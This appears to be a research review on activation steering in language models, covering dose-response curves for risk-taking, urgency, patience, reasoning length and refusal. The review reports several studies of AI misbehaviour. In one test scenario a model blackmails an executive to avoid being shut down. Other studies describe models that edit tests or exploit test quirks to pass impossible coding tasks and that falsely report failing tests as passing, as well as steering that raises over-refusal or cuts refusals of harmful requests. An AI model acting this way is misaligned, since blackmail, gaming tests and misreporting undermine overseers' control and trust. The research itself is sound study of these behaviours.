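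Steering gave more evidence of a common element. The researchers worked out the usual bet size for each balance and round, then subtracted the average activations on unusually cautious bets from those on unusually bold ones. Adding this difference of means at six middle layers made each model bet a larger share of its money, and the share grew with the dose. The largest dose was 9% of the activation norm at each layer. Removing the direction lowered the share by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.052 in Llama. A direction taken from the predictor of risky betting had no more effect than random ones. Similarly, Yap's risk-calibration probe was accurate, but its vector only suppressed behaviour.

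In Gemma, the researchers then tried directions from one game in another, along with a direction shared by all three. Seven of the ten main combinations changed behaviour as predicted, but the researchers had set the pass mark at eight in advance. All three failures were on the mystery wheel, where the model already chose to spin in 82% of rounds and had little room to take more risk. The results suggest that the games have something in common, but it may not be specific to risk, since steering emotions can also change risky behaviour.

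The effect of a given dose also depended on the prompt. Gemma's bets rose more steeply with the dose when it was instructed to set its own target for winnings, and less steeply when it was instructed to maximise its reward. A dose chosen under one set of instructions could therefore produce a different level of risk under another.

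## Can urgency, patience and effort be adjusted?

No published study seems to have steered urgency itself. Researchers have, at least over a limited range, steered three related quantities, which are desperation and calm, preference for sooner or later rewards, and length of reasoning. These don't provide a single control for haste, because a model can stop early in a calm tone or write at length in a desperate one.

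*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) came closest to steering urgency. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks that no program can solve, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed time. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. The urgent one said that a system was down and that every minute of delay affected real users. Usman then made difference-of-means vectors by comparing the model's replies to each message with its replies to a calm one.

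The urgency vector was the longest of the seven, at 41.0. The vector for the "pressure" message, which said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, had a length of 24.1. Yet the replies contained signs of a shortcut in only 3 of 20 runs after the urgent message, compared with 11 of 20 after the pressure message. The urgency vector had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the vector for a message about senior leaders watching a demo, so it probably represents high stakes rather than a shortage of time.

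Usman did not steer with the urgency vector. In a pilot test on four multiple-choice prompts, adding the pressure vector raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 52% to 59% in a 2-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 16% to 12% in the smaller model. Four prompts are too few to explain why the effect reversed.

### Desperation and calm in Claude

Anthropic published a much larger study of emotion in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four steps:

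1. The model wrote short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, such as calm or desperation. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion.
2. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged these activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
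4. They removed the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these carry content unrelated to emotion.

The "desperate" vector makes the word "urgent" more likely, along with "desperate" and "bankrupt", so it overlaps with urgency at least in vocabulary. The emotion vectors differ most in how pleasant the emotion is, and second most in how intense it is. Urgency presumably involves high intensity, but it can be pleasant or unpleasant.

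The vectors also respond to what an amount means in context. The researchers changed only the number in the sentence "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector increased. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* gives the range as 500 to 16,000 mg and reports that activity along the "calm" vector fell. In a similar prompt, changing 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg made no systematic difference in early layers but raised activity along the "terrified" vector in late ones.

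To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues first had the model choose between pairs of activities, adding a vector at half the typical activation norm while it read one of the two options. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise choices, by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively.

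They also steered the model in a test scenario where it plays an AI email assistant. The assistant learns that staff are about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. According to The Decoder, adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. The test used an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

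Steering with the "angry" vector had a less regular effect. At moderate strength it led to more blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with. The blackmail rate would therefore fall at high strength, even though the model's behaviour had become more reckless.

The coding tests had requirements that no legitimate solution could meet, but a program could pass by exploiting a quirk of the test cases. In one test, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time limit. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt. The model then found a pattern shared by all the test cases and used it to cheat. Steering towards desperation made cheating more common, and steering towards calm made it less common.

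When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical. Tone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model has been steered, and someone who reads only the text could miss the effect altogether.

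Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, and stress that they do not imply the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activations. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase, including the emotions of a user or a fictional character. Steering at every token therefore imposes a constant level of a functional emotion that normally varies from phrase to phrase.

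Critics doubt that the vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate an emotion from the situations where it usually occurs. A story about a desperate character is usually also about a desperate situation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations do not narrow attention or speed up decisions. If so, the "desperate" vector lacks the effects that would make desperation a form of urgency.

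### A full dose-response curve for cheating

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating rates for three open models at several steering strengths. The researchers made a vector for "task badness", the state of a task going badly. They used stories the models wrote about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going either well or badly. The models had to avoid emotional words and not say outright how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating.

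The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible, but the unsteered model cheated by editing the tests in 97% of runs. The table shows the results of subtracting the vector. Doses are given as shares of the activation norm, and the log-odds are calculated from the cheating rates.

| Dose | Runs with cheating | Log-odds of cheating | Change from previous dose |
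|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3.5 | |
| −0.125 | 83% | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| −0.25 | 39% | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| −0.375 | 10% | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| −0.5 | 0% | undefined | |

Equal steps in dose change the log-odds by nearly equal amounts, as the simple theory of the S-curve predicts. By this measure, task badness is one of the most predictable controls anyone has tested. On another task, adding the vector raised the model's cheating rate from 41% of runs to 75% at a dose of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25.

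But although the cheating rate fell smoothly, the reason for the fall changed. At a dose of −0.25, the model still detected that the tests contradicted each other. In the runs without cheating, it pointed this out in 99% of its replies to a rejected solution, and it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. That share fell to 54% at −0.375 and to 10% at −0.5. In 13 of 20 runs at −0.5, the model repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. It had stopped cheating because it no longer detected the failure. Ordinary benchmarks showed only a mild sign of this problem, with school mathematics scores falling by 5.8 points.

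Within the safer range, up to 0.25 in either direction, steering mainly changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes before editing the tests. This is close to the everyday meaning of patience. However, extra patience was not especially useful on this task, because no honest fix could work and the model would have done better to stop and say so.

Task badness differs from urgency in that its vector tracks failure rather than time. When the researchers told the model that its fix had failed for the Nth time, activity along the vector rose with N and flattened after about ten failures. Changing the number of seconds the test had taken, which was given in the same sentence, had no comparable effect.

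Subtracting a desperation vector at a dose of 0.25 lowered cheating from 97% to 64%, a smaller drop than task badness produced. A random vector had no effect, but a nostalgia vector lowered cheating to 83%. In log-odds, nostalgia had roughly half the effect of task badness, which is a lot for an emotion with no obvious connection to the task. Part of the effect may therefore come from shifting the model in almost any emotional direction. The comparison is rough because the 97% estimate depends on very few honest runs.

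Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the task-badness vector into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. At the same dose, the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, while the remainder lowered it to 70%. The objection that emotion vectors may represent situations still applies, because the researchers used those vectors to define the emotional part.

Smaller doses worked in the other two models. In Gemma 4 31B, cheating on impossible tasks fell from 42% to 20% at a dose of −0.12 and rose to 56% at +0.06. In GPT-OSS-20B, use of a forbidden shortcut fell from 18.7% to 4.0% at −0.10, but adding the vector did not increase it. Steering had no effect on Gemma in a business task whose instructions did not make clear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

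Even the useful doses are much larger than normal variation. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, activity along the vector rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation norm. A dose of 0.25 is about ten times that rise.

### Stopping too early

Haste can also mean submitting unfinished work. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied travel planning with Qwen3-14B, which often submitted a neat itinerary that broke some of the user's requirements. They made vectors by contrasting activations before these flawed submissions with activations before sound ones, and with activations at points where the model was still making progress.

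They then steered the model at points where it was at risk of submitting too early. Without steering, it kept using its tools 28% of the time. Subtracting the vectors raised this to 38% or 41%, depending on the contrast, while adding them lowered it only to 27% or 25%. The effect is modest and comes mostly from subtraction, and the study did not measure how it changes across several steering strengths.

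Adding information to the prompt had a much larger effect. The model continued 70% of the time when Chen and colleagues listed the unmet requirements, and 87% when they also added suitable next actions. Much of the apparent haste may therefore have come from the model losing track of what remained to be done.

### Preferring later rewards

Patience in economics means giving weight to rewards that arrive later. Researchers often describe it with a hyperbolic discount function, in which a reward r that arrives after t days is worth

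r / (1 + kt)

today. A larger k means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, give a k of about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for language models. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a person and more than $87 to a model.

Their June 2026 study looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine such choices. They trained probes to tell short-term from long-term answers, and used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the choice. They also swapped activations between prompts with different time horizons to see which swaps changed the answer. The methods all identified a broad region, layers 17 to 35, and all except the probes identified attention at layer 24 as especially important.

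The activations for different time horizons lay along a curve, in order from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, they lost this order and separated into two groups, one for the short-term option and one for the long-term. A model can thus represent many time horizons and still have something close to a yes-or-no preference by the time it answers.

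Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probes were most accurate at layer 26. At layer 22, the score for preferring the long-term option rose almost linearly with dose, from 0.17 without steering to 0.68 at a dose of 20, 0.93 at 30 and 1.39 at 50. The total rise of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%. In free-form answers, the model wrote about dealing with immediate problems at negative doses and about strategy at positive doses.

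The usable range ends soon afterwards, because text quality declines at a dose of 60. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that a large push in a straight line leaves the curve on which the horizons lie. They call the evidence for steering suggestive. It covers one small model and one financial task, and they report doses only as raw multipliers.

A more patient model would not necessarily take deadlines into account. The researchers offered the small model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and told it the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time, depending mostly on which option came first. Several leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Steering the small model towards sooner rewards might raise its score on this test without making it use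 the deadline.

The examples used to make a vector also matter. Braun describes a vector for short-sightedness made from questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. Choosing the $10 requires a k of at least 1.29, about 100 times the human figure. A vector made from such answers contrasts ordinary patience with extreme impatience, so it may not capture the difference between a fairly patient model and a very patient one.

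### Setting the length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before answering, and usually write more for harder problems. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations contain an estimate of how long the reasoning will be before it starts. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the question predicted the number of reasoning tokens, with correlations above 0.8.

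The researchers made four difference-of-means vectors by comparing the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems with each harder level. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99. They grew longer as the problems became harder, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning the model wrote. These results fit the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

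Sheng and colleagues then steered with the average of the four vectors, at doses from −0.2 to 0.2 times its length. More negative doses shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, but did not change the length of the final answer. Well-chosen positive doses raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from a competition with only 30 problems, and larger doses did not improve accuracy further.

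This vector may not control effort. The researchers made it by comparing easy problems with hard ones, so it may represent difficulty instead. A model that treats a problem as harder will reason for longer. They also found that steering changes the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning. Making that marker less likely would lengthen the text even if the model had nothing useful to add.

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared fast and slow responses to the same question, so that question difficulty would not affect the comparison. They had noticed that a model's shortest responses tended to begin with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Making a 7-billion-parameter model begin with "To" cut its output to less than a fifth of its usual length, but the model kept only 60% of its accuracy. The researchers used this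 method to collect pairs of responses, then took the main direction in which the activations of each pair differed.

Steering along this direction changed the style of the reasoning as well as its length. The model wrote direct derivations when steered towards the fast end, and checked its work and backtracked more often when steered towards the slow end. Averaged over models and tests, slowing the model down raised accuracy by 0.5 points at a dose of 2 and 1.5 points at 4, but only 1.2 points at 6. The same dose changed length by different amounts in different models, and Lin and colleagues leave making the effect more consistent to future work.

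### When longer output is not more effort

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested how much they could change the length of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning as it solved school mathematics problems in numbered steps. Their vector was the activations just before the final answer minus those just before each new step. Adding it made the model finish sooner, and subtracting it made the model go on for longer.

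Output length changed smoothly in the intended direction up to a dose of about 0.8. Accuracy changed by only about one percentage point at doses up to 0.4, and fewer than 1% of responses contained repetitive loops at doses up to 0.5. Above about 0.8, subtracting the vector still made the output longer, but the model repeated the same steps over and over.

Suppose a model normally solves a problem in five steps of 60 tokens each, or 300 tokens. If a large steering dose makes it repeat the last step 20 more times, the response grows to 1,500 tokens. Measured by length, effort has increased fivefold, although the model has done no new work. Most behaviours fade when the output collapses, but length can keep rising, so a curve that rises steadily with dose may include doses at which the output has already collapsed.

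Useful effort has to be measured differently, such as by counting the steps that add something new or the errors that the model corrects. Even meaningful extra text may not help. When Sun and colleagues inserted "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer, accuracy fell by 30.5 points, largely because the model abandoned correct solutions.

### Telling a model to hurry

A user can also express urgency directly. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now."

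| Questions | Average change in length | Change in accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (OpenBookQA) | −10.6% | −0.4 to +0.9 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −8.4% | −0.3 to +0.9 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −5.5% | +0.2 to +4.2 points |

The models gave somewhat shorter answers when asked to be quick, and their accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets. On the science questions, three models improved by about 3 to 4 points and three stayed almost the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models digressed less. The science set has only 198 questions, so a gain of 4 points means about eight more right answers.

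When Sheng and colleagues shortened reasoning by steering, accuracy generally fell. Asking for shorter answers did little harm, but it shortened them only slightly. Steering might do equally little harm if it removed only 5% to 10% of the text, so these results don't show that asking is the better way to save time.

A countdown can set many levels of urgency, whereas a sentence about being in a hurry sets only one. Wang and colleagues also had models search a grid for a bomb, in a game where every token of reasoning used up time. QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B wrote less per move as time ran out. Qwen 2.5 72B, which was already brief, barely changed. A fourth model cut its reasoning sharply after the first move even in a version with no time limit, so time pressure did not cause every drop in length.

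Models may respond more to being told to hurry than to knowing how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes negotiations in which some models saw the remaining time at every turn, while others saw only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The reminder led to more deals, although it didn't include the remaining time.

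## Can the strength of refusal be set by degrees?

Steering can set a model's refusal rate to intermediate levels. However, raising the rate also makes the model refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal), and under strong steering these refusals can stay high while refusals of harmful requests fall. Controlling the degree of refusal within a single reply is even harder.

### A switch in one reply, a rate over many

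A model usually either helps with a request or refuses it outright. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 90% of the refusals it examined were explicit and that no model hedged. As the dose rises, the model therefore tends to switch from helping with a given request to refusing it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested every whole-number dose over a range and recorded the lowest one that changed the response to each prompt. Because this lowest dose varies between prompts, the refusal rate over many prompts can rise gradually.

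Refusal can also be graded by how much help a reply gives. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses a five-step scale: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. A partly compliant reply gives general information that the user can't act on, without a phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot".

The usual aim is to make a model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. This is difficult because both kinds can share the same words and topics, as *RISA* (2026) points out, so extra caution may increase refusals of both. Its method checks each reply and changes it only if a verifier strongly disagrees, leaving the model's general level of caution unchanged. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits weights instead of activations, chooses the strength of its edit so that the model refuses at most 10% of harmless requests. Within that limit, Llama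 3.1 8B refused 83.6% of harmful requests about crime.

The trade-off gets worse as steering gets stronger because the probability of refusal follows an S-curve. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with a probability of 70% and each harmless one with a probability of 3%, and steering raises the log-odds of both equally. As steering gets stronger, the first probability levels off near 100%, while the second rises faster and faster until it reaches 50%.

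| Rise in log-odds | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3% |
| 1 | 86% | 8% |
| 2 | 95% | 19% |
| 3 | 98% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 63% |

The first unit adds 16 points of correct refusals and 5 points of over-refusal. The fourth adds about 1 point and 25 points.

### Eleven directions with a similar trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off along 11 directions. Each direction was the difference between a model's mean activations on 32 prompts of one kind that it should decline and on 32 harmless prompts. Seven directions concerned safety or content rules, such as those on hate speech and crime. The other four came from requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, required abilities the model lacks or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities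 between pairs of directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, so some pairs were nearly perpendicular and others closely aligned.

The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The researchers chose half of each kind because the unsteered model had refused them, so the rates are not typical of everyday use. The table averages their results for Gemma 2 9B within each group of directions.

| Dose | Harmful refused (safety directions) | Harmless refused (safety directions) | Harmful refused (other directions) | Harmless refused (other directions) |
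|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 24% | 93% | 22% |
| 30 | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The safety directions saturate at lower doses than the other directions, but the trade-off is much the same. A dose of 60 along the other directions has nearly the same effect as a dose of 30 along the safety ones. At equal doses, the two sets have similar effects only at 100, where the model refuses almost everything and makes the right choice on about half the prompts.

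Most of the benefit appears by a dose of 10. Raising the dose from 10 to 30 along the safety directions adds 3 points of correct refusals and about 40 points of over-refusal. The table can't show the effect of doses below 10, because the stated starting rate of 50% for both groups is inconsistent with the much lower over-refusal rate at a dose of 10.

The results for Llama 3 8B include smaller doses. Along the safety directions, a dose of 1 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to an average of 58%, and over-refusal from 26% to 31%. At a dose of 2.5, both rates were close to 100%. Small doses can therefore be fairly selective, but only within a narrow range.

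The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reason the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction derived from requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals of 25 harmful prompts cited its nature or abilities. When they used the safety directions, most refusals cited harm or ethics. In Llama, the reasons matched the directions less closely, and the direction from requests that treat the model as a person also led most often to refusals on safety grounds.

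*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar split in Gemma by raising two sets of 250 autoencoder features. The first set made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, including one about learning Spanish, which the response described as "potentially dangerous". The second caused 7 refusals, on grounds such as that a language model can't personally learn anything. Random features caused none. Changing the direction therefore changes the kind of refusal rather than making it milder.

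### When a larger dose makes a model less safe

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models using one autoencoder feature in each. Refusals of unsafe requests peaked at doses of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to nearly zero at higher doses. Other traits rise and fall in a similar way. The table shows refusal rates in the 4-billion-parameter model without steering and at a dose chosen from the peak range.

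| Test set | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| WildGuard | 40.5% | 54.9% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Mixed instructions | 76.0% | 93.0% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

Even near the peak, over-refusal rose more than correct refusals on all three sets. XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "annihilate" bed bugs. On its 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, steering added about 53 correct refusals and 121 wrong ones. The 100% limit on correct refusals doesn't fully explain this difference, because the log-odds of refusal also rose more for safe prompts (by 3.5) than for unsafe ones (by 2.2). The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a better trade-off on XSTest, where correct refusals rose from 59.5% to 76.0% and over-refusal from 4.4% to 9.6%.

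Stronger steering toward refusal can make a model less safe because it disrupts the model's ability to process a harmful request and write a coherent reply, and refusing requires both. Steering the larger model with a random feature cut its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%, so disruption alone can remove most refusals.

The fall in refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave harmful help. He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so gibberish counted as not refusing, even though it is useless to everyone, including someone planning a crime.

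Joad and colleagues saw a similar decline when they measured refusals with a trained classifier, WildGuard, instead of a list of phrases. They steered Llama with directions built from autoencoder features. As the dose rose from 1.0 to 1.2, refusals of harmful prompts fell along 7 of the 11 directions, although the paper describes refusal as rising monotonically with dose. Along the hate-speech direction, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 98% to 86%. Along the crime direction, the model at the highest dose refused more harmless prompts (98%) than harmful ones (59%).

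### What the scoring misses

Lists of phrases also miss refusals in coherent text. *Look Before You Steer* compared such a list with an independent judge on 160 replies from steered and unsteered models. The judge found 80 refusals. The list flagged 47 replies, 46 of them correctly (98% precision), but this was only 57.5% of the refusals the judge found. The refusal rate was therefore 29% by the list and 50% by the judge.

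Most of the refusals the list missed were soft, such as a reply that objects to a harmful stereotype without saying "I cannot". If soft refusals become common at lower doses than flat ones, the list would miss the early part of the rise and make it look more abrupt than it is. The list also agreed with the judge 78% of the time overall but only 50% at the highest dose, where much of the text had become incoherent.

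Even a more accurate classifier labels each reply only as a refusal or not. Joad and colleagues had three people label 450 replies to XSTest prompts. Where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label on 96.3% of replies, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. They disagreed about roughly 11% of the replies, many of which fall between a full answer and a flat refusal. In one, the model said it couldn't give specific pest-control advice but offered general information. Rating how much help each reply gave would distinguish such cases from both extremes.

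In commercial systems, some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several recent models with 7,664 prompts. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 794 prompts, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Steering the model's activations would not change the filter's decisions. Measured refusal rates also depend on the test. Recent models consistently refused at most 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests.

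### Steering towards constructive alternatives

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to reach the middle of the scale by changing the direction of steering during a reply. They made two difference-of-means vectors. The refusal vector contrasts harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The alternative vector contrasts refusals that explain the problem and suggest something safer with refusals that do neither. They then removed the part of the alternative vector that overlapped with the refusal vector.

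For Llama 3.1 8B, the strengths after i tokens of the reply were

refusal strength = 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative strength = 1 + √(i/512)

The strengths are 1.5 and 1 at the start of the reply, 0.75 and 1.5 after 128 tokens, and 0 and 2 at 512 tokens, the maximum length. The next table shows how the model responded to harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two rows are shares of all replies.

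| | No steering | Refusal vector only | Alternative vector only | Both, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that offer an alternative | 24.5% | 24.4% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| Share of these that are unsafe | 8.6% | 5.5% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Safe alternatives | 22.4% | 23.0% | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Unsafe alternatives | 2.1% | 1.3% | 16.6% | 13.4% |

Staged steering nearly tripled the share of safe alternatives, but it also increased the share of unsafe ones about sixfold. That is a serious drawback for a safety method, although starting with the refusal vector did less harm than using the alternative vector alone. In Qwen2.5 7B, which usually offered alternatives even without steering, the share of safe ones fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

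Over-refusal did not rise in Llama, which answered 93.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts both with and without the method. Kwon and colleagues steered the model only when the prompt's activations, on average, already pointed towards refusal, so most harmless requests were not steered.

The method did not produce a smooth scale of helpfulness either. With the starting refusal strength held at 1.5, the researchers raised the starting alternative strength from 0.5 to 1.0, and the share of replies with an alternative rose from 32.8% to 74.6%. When they raised the alternative strength again, to 1.5, the share was 72.9%. They tried only these three levels, and they scored only whether a reply contained an alternative, not how much help it gave.

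### One refusal scale or several?

Controlling refusal with a single setting would make most sense if all refusals shared one internal variable. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with sets of one, two, three or five directions. A set counted as capturing refusal only if it could reliably both weaken and strengthen it.

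One direction was enough to capture refusals that come from safety training, and extra directions added little. Even five directions did not reliably capture general refusal, which was studied using harmless questions that the model had been told either to answer or to decline. The larger sets of directions still failed part of the test in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. The evidence covers only two fairly small models, with 50 test questions in each condition.

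These results are compatible with the similar trade-offs that Joad and colleagues found. Many different interventions can make a model refuse, but they may not all act on the variable behind its ordinary refusals. A vector made from harmful requests may add refusals on safety grounds without controlling how readily the model declines for other reasons, such as an instruction to avoid a topic or doubt about the answer. Someone who wants to adjust those other refusals would need to measure each kind separately.

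## Why does one dose act differently on different inputs, and can it be adjusted?

A dose that works well on average can have too little effect on one question, too much on another, and the opposite of the intended effect on a third. The S-curve explains some of the differences in size but not the reversals, which you can't see from the average response.

In this invented example, a vector is meant to make a model more cautious. Five questions each start at log-odds of 0, which is a 50% chance of a cautious answer. The table shows how the log-odds change with the dose.

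| Dose | Questions A, B and C | Questions D and E | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |

The average rises in a straight line with the dose, but a dose of 2 raises the chance of a cautious answer to 88% on the first three questions and lowers it to 27% on the other two.

### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first large test of how the effect of steering varies between inputs. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality, opinions and risky behaviour. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the answer that matched the behaviour against the other answer at seven doses from −1.5 to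 1.5, then fitted a straight line to log-odds against dose. A negative slope means steering had the opposite of the intended effect on that question.

In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. A vector with no consistent effect would produce about the same split, so those vectors were close to useless as controls. Some of the variation was systematic, though. In some sets the questions formed two clusters, and sometimes one whole cluster moved the wrong way.

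Some of the variation came from the format of the test. The matching answer was equally often A or B in the training examples, but the corrigibility vector still worked better on questions where the matching answer was B, and the self-awareness vector worked better where it was A. These biases explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 question sets of the same kind in Llama 2 7B Chat. Compared with no steering, a dose of 1 moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no version clearly worked better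 than the rest.

In a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun reports that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the type of prompt. Even for the six behaviours that responded best, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%. These figures count every reversal, however small, so they don't show how much damage the reversals did. They also come from multiple-choice tests on an old and fairly small model.

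### Warning signs in the activations

A difference of means averages the differences within each pair of examples, and these can vary from pair to pair. Suppose one pair differs by (3, 4) and another by (3, −4). Each difference has a length of 5, but the second numbers cancel out in the mean. The resulting steering vector is (3, 0), which has a length of 3 and matches neither pair well.

Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher agreement responded more strongly to steering and had fewer reversals. In their most steerable sets, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable sets it was more than four times as long, because more of the differences cancelled out. This cancellation shortens the vector, so a dose of 1 gives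 a smaller push, which probably explains part of the weaker effect.

The lengths of the individual differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable sets. Braun therefore concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because the differences vary in direction, rather than in length. This limits what adjusting the dose can achieve. A separate dose for each input would solve the problem if inputs needed the same direction but different distances, but the best dose may be zero for an input that needs another direction.

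The other warning sign is overlap between the positive and negative examples when the researchers project them onto the steering vector. They measured the separation between the two groups as

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

If the means are 2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and the groups hardly overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and they overlap heavily. When d′ was higher, effects were stronger and there were fewer reversals.

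A different check predicts whether a model's next word can be steered at all. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's final output step to activations at earlier layers and recorded how often this already gave the right next token. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the highest rate at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised the target word's probability by 77 percentage points, while the rise for concepts related to odd and even numbers was typically below one point.

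These checks take little compute and can help people avoid using a bad vector. But they describe a whole behaviour or concept, so they can't identify the particular questions on which steering will backfire.

### When the prompt overrides the vector

The rest of the prompt can also cancel the effect of steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) studied the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a numeric score for each trait. They then used linear regression to find directions in the model's activations that predicted these scores.

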